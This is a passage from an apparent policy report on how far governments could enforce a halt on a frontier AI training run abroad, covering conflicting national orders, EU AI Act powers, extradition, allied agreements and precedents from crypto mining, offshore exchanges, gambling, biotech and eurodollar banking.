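An AI developer with laboratories in two countries could split in the same way. Each laboratory has local managers, staff and bank accounts, and most people will obey the government that can arrest them. The Dutch order named entities around the world, but the Chinese plants still operated independently.

An AI laboratory might break away more easily than a chip factory. Nexperia's Chinese plants had to replace their European wafers, which gave headquarters some leverage. A laboratory with its own cluster and a full copy of the weights and code could keep training without supplies from headquarters. If the developer's home state had ordered a halt, headquarters might stop while the laboratory continued as a second developer.

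The developer could reduce this risk by keeping complete copies of its most capable models in one country and giving the other laboratory only remote access. A government that foresaw a halt could require this. The host state might object, because its researchers would work with a model that a foreign government could switch off.

Intellectual property law would be only a partial remedy. Under the reasoning in the Hague ruling, a European court could stop a breakaway laboratory from selling its model in the EU, but not from using it at home. The case also shows that American ownership rules can backfire. Washington was trying to restrict Wingtech, but its rule helped set off a dispute that left the Chinese plants beyond the reach of Dutch courts.

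### The European Commission's powers over models

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

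*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. The regulation also lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Christoph (2026) warns in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small. A shortage of evaluators would matter less for an urgent withdrawal than for routine supervision, but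 the Commission would still need evidence.

An order to withdraw a model from Europe would rarely create a true conflict, because American law generally does not require a developer to serve Europeans. The US government might want the model to stay on sale and might retaliate against the EU, but the developer could obey the order without breaking American law.

Safety measures could cause more trouble if they also changed the model for Americans. In 2025 the FTC warned technology companies that weakening promised security to satisfy a foreign government could break US consumer law. Skadden's *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (2025) adds that, in the agency's view, a foreign legal demand does not change what counts as unfair or deceptive. A developer could usually avoid this problem with a separate European version.

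When the British government ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data, Apple withdrew the encryption feature from Britain and fought the order in court. According to AppleInsider's *FTC draws hard line on foreign driven censorship data demands*, the government backed down in August 2025 after months of American pressure.

A demand for access to weights is the most likely source of a true conflict. Suppose the US government brings back the June 2026 licence requirement for foreign users, and the Commission tells the developer to give its evaluators access. Granting access without a licence would break American law, while refusing could bring a European fine of up to $1.8 billion for a company with a turnover of $60 billion. But wilful breaches of US export controls can carry up to 20 years in prison, and most of the executives would live in the United States. They would almost certainly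 refuse the Commission and ask Washington for a licence. The Next Web (2026) noted that during the June suspension, the EU had to seek access from the White House, not from Anthropic.

### Whose order usually prevails

When national orders conflict, a developer usually obeys the state that can most quickly arrest its leaders or seize assets it cannot replace. For an American developer, that is normally the United States, where its executives, investors and most of its computers are. This helps to explain why Anthropic obeyed the June order. China had similar power over the founders of Manus even after the company moved to Singapore.

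A host state can still prevail over what is on its soil, as France did with Fruehauf's subsidiary and China did with Nexperia's plants. In both cases, local managers were willing to run the business without the foreign headquarters. Without such people, a host state that ordered the Malaysian run to continue might have the building and the chips but nobody able to operate them.

Conflicting national orders favour a project that wants to continue, because a halt order has to prevail at every site that has both the weights and enough chips, while the project needs only one such site to keep going. The US government could get the parent company to obey and still lose control of the training run if Malaysia took over a working cluster with a saved copy of the model and engineers willing to stay.

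## Help from allied governments

The US government would not have to reach a cluster abroad if the host government stopped the training run itself. Malaysia or the European host could send inspectors the same day. But foreign courts will not automatically enforce an American halt order, and most formal requests for help take longer than a training run.

### Why a foreign court would refuse

Courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes, such as those over unpaid debts, but by long tradition they refuse to enforce another state's penal, revenue or public law. Penal law covers fines and other penalties owed to the state, revenue law covers taxes, and public law covers other claims in which a state asserts its governmental powers. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), for example, the House of Lords rejected India's claim for tax from an English company that was being wound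 up.

The leading case on public law is *Attorney-General (UK) v Heinemann Publishers Australia* (1988). In 1985 the British government sued in New South Wales to stop the publication of *Spycatcher*, a memoir by Peter Wright, a retired officer of the British security service MI5. The government relied on Wright's duty of confidence, which sounds like an ordinary private claim. The High Court of Australia looked at the purpose of the claim and refused to enforce it, because Britain was protecting its interests as a government.

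A halt order is more plainly a use of government power than the *Spycatcher* claim was, so an English or Malaysian court would almost certainly refuse to enforce it. Britain lost the *Spycatcher* case in Australia but still delayed the book there by about two years, because the publisher promised to hold it back while the case went on. A developer determined to finish its run would be unlikely to make a similar promise.

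The American parent company could have more success than the US government. If it obeyed the order and some of its London researchers did not, it could sue them for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets. An English judge can grant an urgent injunction within hours. The researchers might reply that the company was only acting for the US government. In *Peter Buchanan Ltd v McVey*, decided in 1950, an Irish court rejected a Scottish company's claim because its liquidator was really collecting British tax. The parent company's claim would be stronger because it has its own commercial reasons for wanting its weights back, but this route doesn't help if the parent company wants the run to continue.

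### Help with a criminal case

Prosecutors can ask another country for evidence through mutual legal assistance, or for a suspect through extradition. Extradition normally requires dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Britain generally requires dual criminality too before police search premises or seize property for a foreign investigation. Under the extradition treaty between Britain and the United States, the offence must carry at least a year in prison in both countries. Defying an American halt order would not be a British crime unless Britain had a similar law.

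Dual criminality is less of an obstacle when the developer has also lied to someone. Canada did not have the American sanctions on Iran underlying the charges against Huawei's Meng Wanzhou, but in 2020 a Canadian judge still found dual criminality because deceiving a bank is fraud in both countries. A developer that lied to a European cloud provider about its customer or purpose could face a similar charge.

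Both procedures are slow. A White House review group estimated in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States for online records took about ten months on average. The British software entrepreneur Mike Lynch, whom a jury later acquitted, reached an American court in May 2023, three and a half years after the US government requested his extradition. An arrest can come much sooner. Canadian police detained Meng the day after a judge issued the warrant. Arresting the few engineers who can run a cluster might interrupt the training, although extraditing them to the United States could take years.

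### Agreements between regulators

Regulators can cooperate without a criminal case. More than 120 securities regulators have signed an agreement to exchange information, and a 2016 version adds help with freezing assets where the regulators' own laws allow it. These agreements would help officials trace a developer's money, but they don't authorize anyone to shut down computers.

Competition law has a procedure closer to a request for a halt. Under "positive comity", one country's competition authority asks another country's authority to use its own law against conduct in its territory that harms the requesting country. In January 1997 the US Justice Department asked the European Commission to investigate whether European airlines were disadvantaging Sabre, an American booking system. The Commission settled its case against Air France in July 2000.

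| Route | Measured example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Average request to the United States, 2013 estimate | 10 months |
| Extradition | Mike Lynch, Britain to the United States | 3.5 years |
| Request to another regulator | Sabre and Air France | 3.5 years |
| Ally's own emergency order | Dutch order against Nexperia, 2025 | In force the same day |

A developer with a prepared cluster abroad could restart within days, and the half-finished run in the earlier example would be complete four to eight weeks after the order. Only the last route in the table is quick enough.

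### Orders under an ally's own law

A host government that issues an order under its own law is regulating its own territory, so the order avoids both the public-law rule and the argument about jurisdiction. The Dutch action against Nexperia shows that a minister can use an old emergency law within a day, though that order did not keep control of the company's Chinese plants. It is harder to say whether existing laws cover a training run.

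The closest British powers are general ones. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can prohibit activities by emergency regulation if serious harm in the United Kingdom is happening or about to happen. The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after at most 30 days, though ministers can then make new ones. Ministers did not use this power even in the Covid-19 pandemic, and a judge might doubt that an unfinished model in Malaysia was about to cause such harm. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is easier to use but narrower. It lets ministers freeze an acquisition while they review it, so it might stop a British company from acquiring the model's weights, but not a developer from continuing its own work.

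Such drastic measures are probably unnecessary for the London office. It has researchers and perhaps saved copies, but no training cluster, and the parent company could cut off its staff's remote access to machines elsewhere. British help would matter most if some of the researchers sided with the project.

The EU AI Act does little to help with the rented machines, because it exempts development before a model goes on the market. National law may help more. If the machines were in Germany, the economy ministry could consider using the country's Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which allows it to restrict a particular transaction with a foreign party to avert a danger to security. Such an order lapses after six months. The law seems to apply, since renting computing capacity to an American developer is a transaction with a foreign party, but no government is publicly known to have used it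 or anything similar against a training run.

Some allies could probably stop a run immediately by stretching laws written for other purposes, but their ministers would first have to be convinced of the danger. A government that plans to use halt orders would therefore do better to show its evidence to the likely host states while the run is still under discussion at home.

Informal pressure can be quicker than any of this. In late 2023, US officials reportedly asked ASML to cancel some deliveries of chipmaking machines to China shortly before tighter rules took effect, and the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for them. The US has since made broader demands. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a leaked State Department letter telling 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. Allies would find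 it far easier to grant a request about one training run than to choose between the two powers.

### What it took to align chip controls

Controls on chipmaking equipment are the best evidence of how allies respond when the United States wants them to restrict their own companies. The United States announced its controls on 7 October 2022, before its allies had agreed to match them. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, calls this a major diplomatic gamble. Acting alone, the US government could hurt China's chip industry in the short term, but Japanese and Dutch companies might have taken over the sales that American companies gave up.

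Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking tools on 27 January 2023, according to Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023). TechSpot's *Netherlands and Japan agree to restrict export of chipmaking tools to China* says the agreement ended two years of negotiations, prolonged by fears for ASML and the Japanese toolmakers Tokyo Electron and Nikon. The two governments then had to write their rules. Japan's took effect on 23 July and covered 23 categories of equipment, according to Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023). The Dutch licence requirement began on 1 September, according to Baker McKenzie (2023).

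That was 329 days after the American announcement, long enough for the 58-day training run in the earlier example to finish more than five times over. But ministers were under no pressure to act within days, and they were asking successful companies to give up sales for years. Stopping one customer's run would cost a host much less. The Dutch and Japanese timetable is a reasonable guide to how long it takes to agree on a permanent common rule, but it overstates how long governments would need to respond to a single emergency.

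Washington also made concessions. Japan's controls did not single out China, and the Dutch government kept the decision on each licence. When the United States extended its rules to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from certain listed countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Blank Rome (2024) notes that a country could also qualify for an exclusion by adopting "equivalent" controls. Allies that regulated their own companies thus avoided some American regulation, and the same bargain could work for halting AI projects.

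By late 2026 this arrangement was under strain. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict China's access to an older generation of lithography machines and to servicing for machines already delivered there. It would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" (People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026)). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting on 30 November, after which the EU's trade commissioner said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026)). People's Daily Online and Xinhua belong to the Chinese state and have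 an interest in emphasizing the dispute, but the ministers made their objections publicly.

Some of the resentment comes from the exceptions Washington makes for itself. It decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China while asking partners for restraint. Pablo Chavez, of the Center for a New American Security, summed this up in an article published by CEPA, another think tank, as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington". An ally asked to stop a run would have a similar complaint if American projects of the same size were still going.

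### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, might seem suited to enforcing halts. Seven countries launched it in December 2025, and its declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026 (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026). The EU joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

The commitments are vague. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members recognise the importance of cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies". The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the text as non-binding and finds no new semiconductor policies in it. The separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 countries had signed by August, aims for "a pro-growth regulatory environment". A developer resisting a halt could cite that aim with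 some justification.

Ten members went a little further on 15 November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that it defines sensitive technologies to include software and knowledge whose illicit transfer could threaten security, calls for stronger enforcement of national policies, and proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience. It creates no treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Smuggling half-trained weights out of the United States could well count as an illicit transfer, but continuing to train on a cluster that was already abroad would be harder to count as one. Britain signed, but the EU did not, and neither did Malaysia or the Netherlands, the two places in the worked case with machines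 to stop. The security working group could still draft a procedure for urgent requests, which would be more useful than another declaration.

### Agreements made before an emergency

Under mutual recognition, each member would carry out another's halt order without reopening the decision. EU countries already do something similar with orders to freeze property in criminal cases. In an urgent case, the receiving authority has 48 hours to decide whether to recognise the order and another 48 to freeze the property. At that speed, a halt order would take effect on the rented European machines within four days.

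Governments may be unwilling to promise to shut down a business on their soil on another government's word, particularly after the June 2026 order, which rested on secret evidence. The members could therefore recognise only a short pause, say 30 days, during which the issuing government would have to show its evidence. Because developers save their progress, a mistaken pause would delay the work and cost money, but the developer would not lose the model. At late-2026 prices, renting 20,000 B300 chips for 30 days costs about $100 million, which the issuing government could agree to repay if its evidence failed. That expense seems reasonable for a serious warning, provided that governments do not issue many.

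A second proposal would limit access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would regulate frontier training at home, and an international agency would check that they did. Countries without an approved system could not import large quantities of the best chips. Belfield thinks supplier countries would have good reason to refuse to supply a compute haven, which would undercut their own safety rules and their companies. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not avoid the restrictions for long by stockpiling them.

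Belfield acknowledges the risk that the scheme would divide countries into those allowed to have a powerful technology and those forbidden it, as critics say of the nuclear treaty. The Gulf states might resent the conditions, and excluded countries would have more reason to smuggle chips or make their own. The reply is that export controls already divide countries, and this agreement would at least offer a way in. That argument is persuasive for countries that want to keep buying chips for years, but the agreement would not affect a cluster already running unless its chips need regular permission to keep working, a hardware feature Belfield lists as possible. The proposal also assumes that frontier training will keep needing more compute. If developers can match last year's best models with far fewer chips, as the recent Claude models suggest, withholding chips will stop fewer projects.

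The most ambitious proposal is a treaty led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, with approval and monitoring required from 10^22 upwards. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned level, while the 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would need 14 hours. An order issued after such a run began would come too late, so the treaty relies on inspectors already on site. Inspectors in Malaysia would be there with Malaysia's consent, so the US government would not need to give orders about foreign machines.

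Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, that the United States would lose its lead under it, and that inspections could leak secrets. They argue that governments need a text ready in case their view of the danger changes, and that they can build up to it in stages. This is a good argument for preparing a treaty, but it does not make one likely. The governments that signed the pro-growth statement in 2026 were moving in a different direction, and distrust between Washington and Beijing would make the inspections hard to negotiate.

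### The smallest group that would be enough

For the run in the worked case, the United States needs help from only two other governments, Malaysia and the European host, because only those two places outside American territory have both the weights and a usable cluster. British help would be useful against disobedient staff. Neither China nor the chip suppliers would have to do anything.

Two governments are enough only until the developer finds another cluster, which would probably take one to three months. To block that move, the United States would need cooperation from the other countries that have large clusters not operated by American companies. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and India are likely candidates, but public data do not allow a firm list. To prevent new clusters as well, the United States would need help from the other places that dominate the chip supply chain, which Belfield lists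 as Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. All four were already taking part in the American-led chip controls in 2024.

A halt meant to last for years would also need China's participation. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without the rest of the world would gain perhaps a couple of years. On these rough assumptions, the smallest group that could sustain a long halt is about ten governments: the United States, China, the four other suppliers, and a few host states such as Malaysia.

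## What other industries did when rules tightened

No government is known to have pursued a halted AI project across a border, but governments have pursued crypto exchanges, bookmakers and banks that operated from abroad. Crypto miners and scientists have also moved after a rule changed. These cases differ in what moved, how quickly it moved, what still tied it to the regulating government, and how long enforcement took.

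### Bitcoin miners leaving China

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for a government forcing a large amount of computing hardware to stop or move. Miners run machines that guess answers to a mathematical puzzle, and about every ten minutes one miner wins newly created bitcoins. The hashrate, the total number of guesses per second across the network, is a rough measure of how much mining hardware is running worldwide.

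China's government announced its crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May 2021. Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021) reported that the network's hashrate fell 38% in June and that declared mining in mainland China dropped to practically nothing. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) dates the hashrate's lowest point to 27 June and its almost complete recovery to 21 December, 177 days later. By February 2022 the hashrate had reached a new record.

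Some machines moved much faster than that. By late July, the Shenzhen company BIT Mining was running equipment outside China, according to The Block's *Bitcoin, Ethereum hash rates start recovering as Chinese miners redeploy overseas* (2021). *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of processors crossing the border and Kazakh mining companies overwhelmed with calls from owners who wanted to relocate there.

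| Country | Share of hashrate, April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% (declared) | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% |

The August shares overstate how much hardware had arrived, because a country's share rises when the rest of the network shrinks. In absolute terms, the Cambridge researchers found that American mining grew by about 2 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second each month in the first half of 2021, and by more than 6 a month from June to the following January.

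That acceleration is consistent with machines being relocated, but new machines could also have caused it. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that the network issues the same number of new bitcoins however many machines compete for them. When the Chinese machines shut down, every miner elsewhere earned more and had a reason to expand. The recovery therefore combines relocated machines with expansion by miners elsewhere, and the network totals don't show how much each contributed.

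Some of the mining machines in China probably never left. Declared Chinese mining went from zero in August to 22% of the network in September. The Cambridge researchers doubted that anyone could have built so much capacity in a month, and thought it more likely that miners had kept operating and misreported their location. In January 2022 China still had about 40 exahashes per second. Its 46% share in April 2021 would have been about 69 exahashes per second if the network was the same size as in January 2021. On that rough estimate, more than half of China's mining survived the ban, even though the government had full police powers over the sites.

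The 2021 ban still had not ended Bitcoin mining in China by 2026. In *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, Philpot (2026) estimates that China had 12.2% of the world's hashrate in the third quarter of 2026, the third-largest share of any country. Philpot works for Luxor, which sells services to miners. *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* attributes the comeback to cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in some provinces.

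Kazakhstan proved an unreliable host. Power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown interrupted mining there in the winter after China's ban, and the government raised taxes and began to pursue unregistered miners. By 2026 the country had dropped out of the top ten. Kazakhstan had not been defending the miners against China, and a shortage of electricity was enough to turn the government against them without foreign pressure.

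The same ban hit Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, whose miners then used graphics processors instead of chips built only for Bitcoin. Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* that Ethereum's computing power fell by 26% from its peak, compared with 51% for Bitcoin. They mainly studied how evenly miners shared the work of producing blocks, the batches of transactions in the currency's records. By that measure Ethereum barely changed, while Bitcoin took more than six months to recover. Ju and colleagues think general-purpose hardware helped because owners could resell it, use it for something else or switch to rented machines.

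AI chips are descended from those graphics processors, so the finding could favour a fleeing developer if the hardware explains it. That is hard to tell, because less of Ethereum's mining was in China to begin with. The paper tries to correct for this using the size of each currency's fall in computing power, but it has only two currencies to compare. It also puts China's share of Bitcoin mining before the ban at about 75%, which was right for September 2019. The share had fallen to 46% by April 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*.

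Ju and colleagues also studied what happened when a cloud provider cut off its customers. On 2 November 2022, the German company Hetzner shut down servers running Solana, a cryptocurrency that relies on deposits of its own coins instead of heavy computation. About a fifth of the network, weighted by deposits, went offline that day. The spread of work across the network recovered in roughly 49 days, as operators set up elsewhere.

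A computing provider can cut off a customer within hours, as Microsoft did with Nayara, but the customer may need only weeks to find a replacement. Solana's operators found replacements easily because each needed only an ordinary server. A developer that lost 20,000 connected chips would have far fewer alternatives.

### Crypto exchanges with American customers

The United States got better results against two crypto exchanges, largely because they would not give up American customers. BitMEX, which let people bet on cryptocurrency prices, was a Seychelles company. It had never had an employee there, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2020) from the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator. The complaint alleged that BitMEX worked from New York, San Francisco and Milwaukee, among other places, and had taken deposits from at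 least 85,000 accounts linked to the United States. Two of its three founders were American citizens with property in the United States.

BitMEX announced its withdrawal from the American market in about September 2015. *Founders Of Cryptocurrency Exchange Plead Guilty To Bank Secrecy Act Violations*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, calls that withdrawal a sham. Prosecutors indicted the founders in September 2020 for failing to run anti-money-laundering checks. Arthur Hayes and Benjamin Delo pleaded guilty in February 2022 and agreed to pay $10 million each.

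Binance followed a similar course on a larger scale. It opened in 2017 and soon had more customers in the United States than in any other country. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, the company announced in 2019 that it would block American customers, but then helped its most valuable American traders stay. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to offences including sanctions violations under IEEPA, the emergency powers law. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion, about 2.7 times the profit it had made from American users, and to accept an outside monitor for three years.

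Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, was a Canadian living in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. He gave himself up anyway, according to The Peak's *C ya, CZ*. He probably did so because his company needed a settlement. The case supports the view that a government can reach a person through an asset even when it cannot arrest them.

Neither exchange closed. The authorities wanted the companies to check their customers and pay penalties, which a company can do while still operating. A halt order requires much more, since the developer must stop work. Prosecutors also have less leverage, because a training run has no American customers for the developer to lose.

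The punishments did not last, either. President Trump pardoned BitMEX's three founders and the company that ran the exchange in March 2025, according to Reuters' *Trump pardons BitMEX co-founders, White House official says*. He pardoned Zhao that October (Weiss, 2025, *Trump pardons Binance founder Changpeng Zhao*). A developer weighing defiance would notice that both companies were still in business and that their founders had been pardoned within a few years, though nobody could have counted on those pardons in 2020.

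### Online gambling

Online bookmakers were an early test of whether executives could stay out of prosecutors' reach by working abroad. In the late 1990s Jay Cohen, an American, ran World Sports Exchange from Antigua, where it was licensed, and took bets from Americans by phone and internet. After US prosecutors charged him in 1998, he went home to fight the case, lost, and was sentenced to 21 months in prison. His two indicted partners stayed in Antigua, and the site kept operating until 2013.

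BetonSports, a bigger target, had shares traded in London, operations in Costa Rica, and mostly American customers. On 16 July 2006, federal agents arrested its British chief executive, David Carruthers, as he changed planes in Dallas on the way from London to Costa Rica. The company stopped taking American bets within weeks and soon collapsed. Carruthers was later sentenced to 33 months in prison. The arrest achieved what years of public warnings to the industry had not, but it depended on an executive choosing to fly through Texas, and others in the business could avoid the country after that.

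Congress then passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which became law on 13 October 2006. The act made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept most kinds of payment for unlawful online bets, and it required regulators to make banks and card companies block such payments. PartyGaming, a Gibraltar company listed in London, lost more than half its market value on the first trading day after Congress passed the bill. The company shut out American players as soon as the president signed it.

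PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed and took over much of the business that PartyGaming gave up. Both were private companies, so they had no share price to protect, and they argued that the law did not cover poker. Banks did not have to comply fully with the payment rules until June 2010. On 15 April 2011, four and a half years after the law passed, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against the founders of the two companies and of a third, Absolute Poker. The prosecutors accused the sites of tricking banks into handling gambling payments, seized their web addresses and froze dozens of bank accounts in several countries.

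The sites stopped offering real-money games to Americans within days. PokerStars settled in 2012, agreeing to pay $731 million over several years without admitting wrongdoing, and kept serving players elsewhere. Its founder, Isai Scheinberg, stayed away from the United States until January 2020, when he surrendered in New York. A judge sentenced him to time served and fined him $30,000.

Antigua tried to defend its gambling industry by complaining to the World Trade Organization in 2003 that the United States had promised to open its market to foreign gambling services. The WTO's appeal judges largely agreed in 2005. They accepted that a country may restrict gambling to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it held foreign companies and American horse-race betting companies to the same rules. The United States did not comply. In 2007 arbitrators valued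 Antigua's loss at $21 million a year, far below the $3.4 billion it had asked for, and let it suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year in retaliation. Antigua is not publicly known to have done so.

Malaysia could expect something similar if it won a legal argument over the training run in the worked case. A ruling would embarrass the United States and might help in negotiations, but it would not bring back American payments, chips or engineers.

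Americans never stopped betting offshore. The American Gaming Association, which represents licensed casinos and so benefits from a high figure, estimated in 2022 that Americans bet about $64 billion a year with illegal bookmakers and offshore sites. The payment law drove out the large listed companies and left a smaller, less reputable offshore industry. That might be a reasonable result for gambling, but a single surviving AI project could be enough to cause harm if it built a dangerous model.

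### Limits on money and bans in biotechnology

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed on that date. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, but many universities kept separate laboratories for this work to avoid using federally funded equipment.

The policy's effects are unusually well measured. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, found that American groups published about a third of the field's papers in 2002 and about a quarter in 2004. Because that share could have fallen just from other countries starting to catch up, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared stem-cell papers with papers in similar fields that the policy did not affect. They estimated that American output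 fell to 35% to 40% below what it would have been without the policy.

Most of that shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, led by researchers at elite American universities and by Americans working with foreign partners. A few scientists moved abroad, most famously Roger Pedersen, who left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, in 2001. But collaboration seems to have mattered more than emigration. California voters approved $3 billion for the field in 2004, and President Obama lifted the restriction in 2009.

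Most stem-cell scientists stayed because they could keep their jobs, homes and colleagues by changing projects or finding another source of money. This suggests that a mild restriction drives few people abroad. Finding another source of money would help a halted AI developer less, because frontier developers already rely mostly on private funding. For the same reason, a government that only withdrew its own funding would barely slow them.

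The US government again used funding to restrict research in October 2014, when it paused new grants for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause covered 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later made exceptions for ten of them. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and introduced case-by-case review. No study comparable to those on stem cells has estimated how much of this work moved abroad, and 21 projects would be too few for a reliable estimate.

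Grant conditions can apply to work abroad, though. In 2016 the NIH let the American group EcoHealth Alliance continue work on bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan, provided it stopped and notified the agency if any altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said EcoHealth had not promptly reported a relevant result, which EcoHealth disputed. Either way, officials in Maryland depended on the grant recipient to tell them what was happening in China. A government monitoring a subsidiary's training run in Malaysia would have the same difficulty.

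Rules on altering human embryos come closer to a ban. Since December 2015 Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to spend money on reviewing applications to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. This is formally only a limit on the agency's budget, but nobody can lawfully run such a trial in the United States without the agency's permission, so it prevents these trials.

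The New York fertility doctor John Zhang carried out part of a procedure in Mexico, where the rules were looser. His team moved the nucleus of a patient's egg into a donor's egg to replace the patient's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy. They transferred the resulting embryo to the patient in Mexico, and she gave birth to a boy in April 2016. In August 2017, 16 months after the birth, the FDA told Zhang in a letter that he could not lawfully export such embryos or market the technique.

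Companies with more ambitious projects have since looked abroad. According to press reports in 2025, the American start-up Preventive had considered the United Arab Emirates for work on edited embryos, and Bootstrap Bio had considered Honduras. Such a project fits in a clinic and needs no rare equipment, so it is much easier to set up abroad than a frontier training run.

The embryo cases share one feature with AI that gambling and banking lack: the result cannot be undone. China jailed the scientist He Jiankui for three years in December 2019, which may have deterred others, but more than a year earlier he had announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited.

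### Dollars in London

The largest move in any of these industries met very little resistance. In the 1950s, banks in London began to take deposits in dollars, known as eurodollars. American rules helped the business grow. Regulation Q capped the interest banks in the United States could pay, while banks in London could offer more. From 1963, a tax made it expensive for foreigners to raise money in New York, and controls in 1965 and 1968 limited lending and investment abroad by American banks and companies.

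Borrowers and depositors went to London, and American banks followed by opening branches there. In the decade to 1973, the number of American banks with foreign branches grew from about ten to more than a hundred. The eurodollar market grew from about $10 billion in the mid-1960s to well over $100 billion. The United States ended its capital controls in January 1974, but the market stayed in London.

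The London dollar market is the clearest case of regulatory flight in the group. The British authorities welcomed the business. American officials could have given orders to the parent banks, but they mostly tolerated the market, partly because foreigners who were content to hold dollars in London had less reason to exchange them for American gold. The market's growth shows how far an activity can move when both governments are willing, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if the home state were determined to prevent the move. The aftermath may be more relevant to AI. If a long halt led developers to build clusters and teams abroad, lifting it would not necessarily bring them home.

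Banks also remained tied to New York after the move, because they usually settle large dollar payments through accounts at banks in the United States, wherever the customers are. Decades later, American prosecutors used this tie against foreign banks. The French bank BNP Paribas had handled billions of dollars of payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, much of it lawful under European rules at the time. In June 2014 it pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions, in conduct going back to 2004, and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion. New York's regulator also suspended part of its dollar clearing for a year, starting in 2015.

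With the Swiss bank UBS, prosecutors relied more on its large American business. UBS had helped Americans hide money from the tax authorities. In February 2009 it paid $780 million and named some of the customers, and that August the Swiss government agreed to process a request for about 4,450 accounts. The agreement took the two governments months to negotiate because Swiss secrecy law forbade UBS to hand over the names on its own.

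Wegelin, a Swiss bank founded in 1741, had no branches outside Switzerland, but it used an account at UBS in Connecticut for its dollar payments. The US government seized more than $16 million from that account in 2012, and Wegelin pleaded guilty the following January and closed. If a bank with no American office could not survive losing access to dollar payments, a relocated AI developer would have trouble too. But the case took about a year, and a developer that had prepaid for its electricity could do a great deal in that time.

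### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

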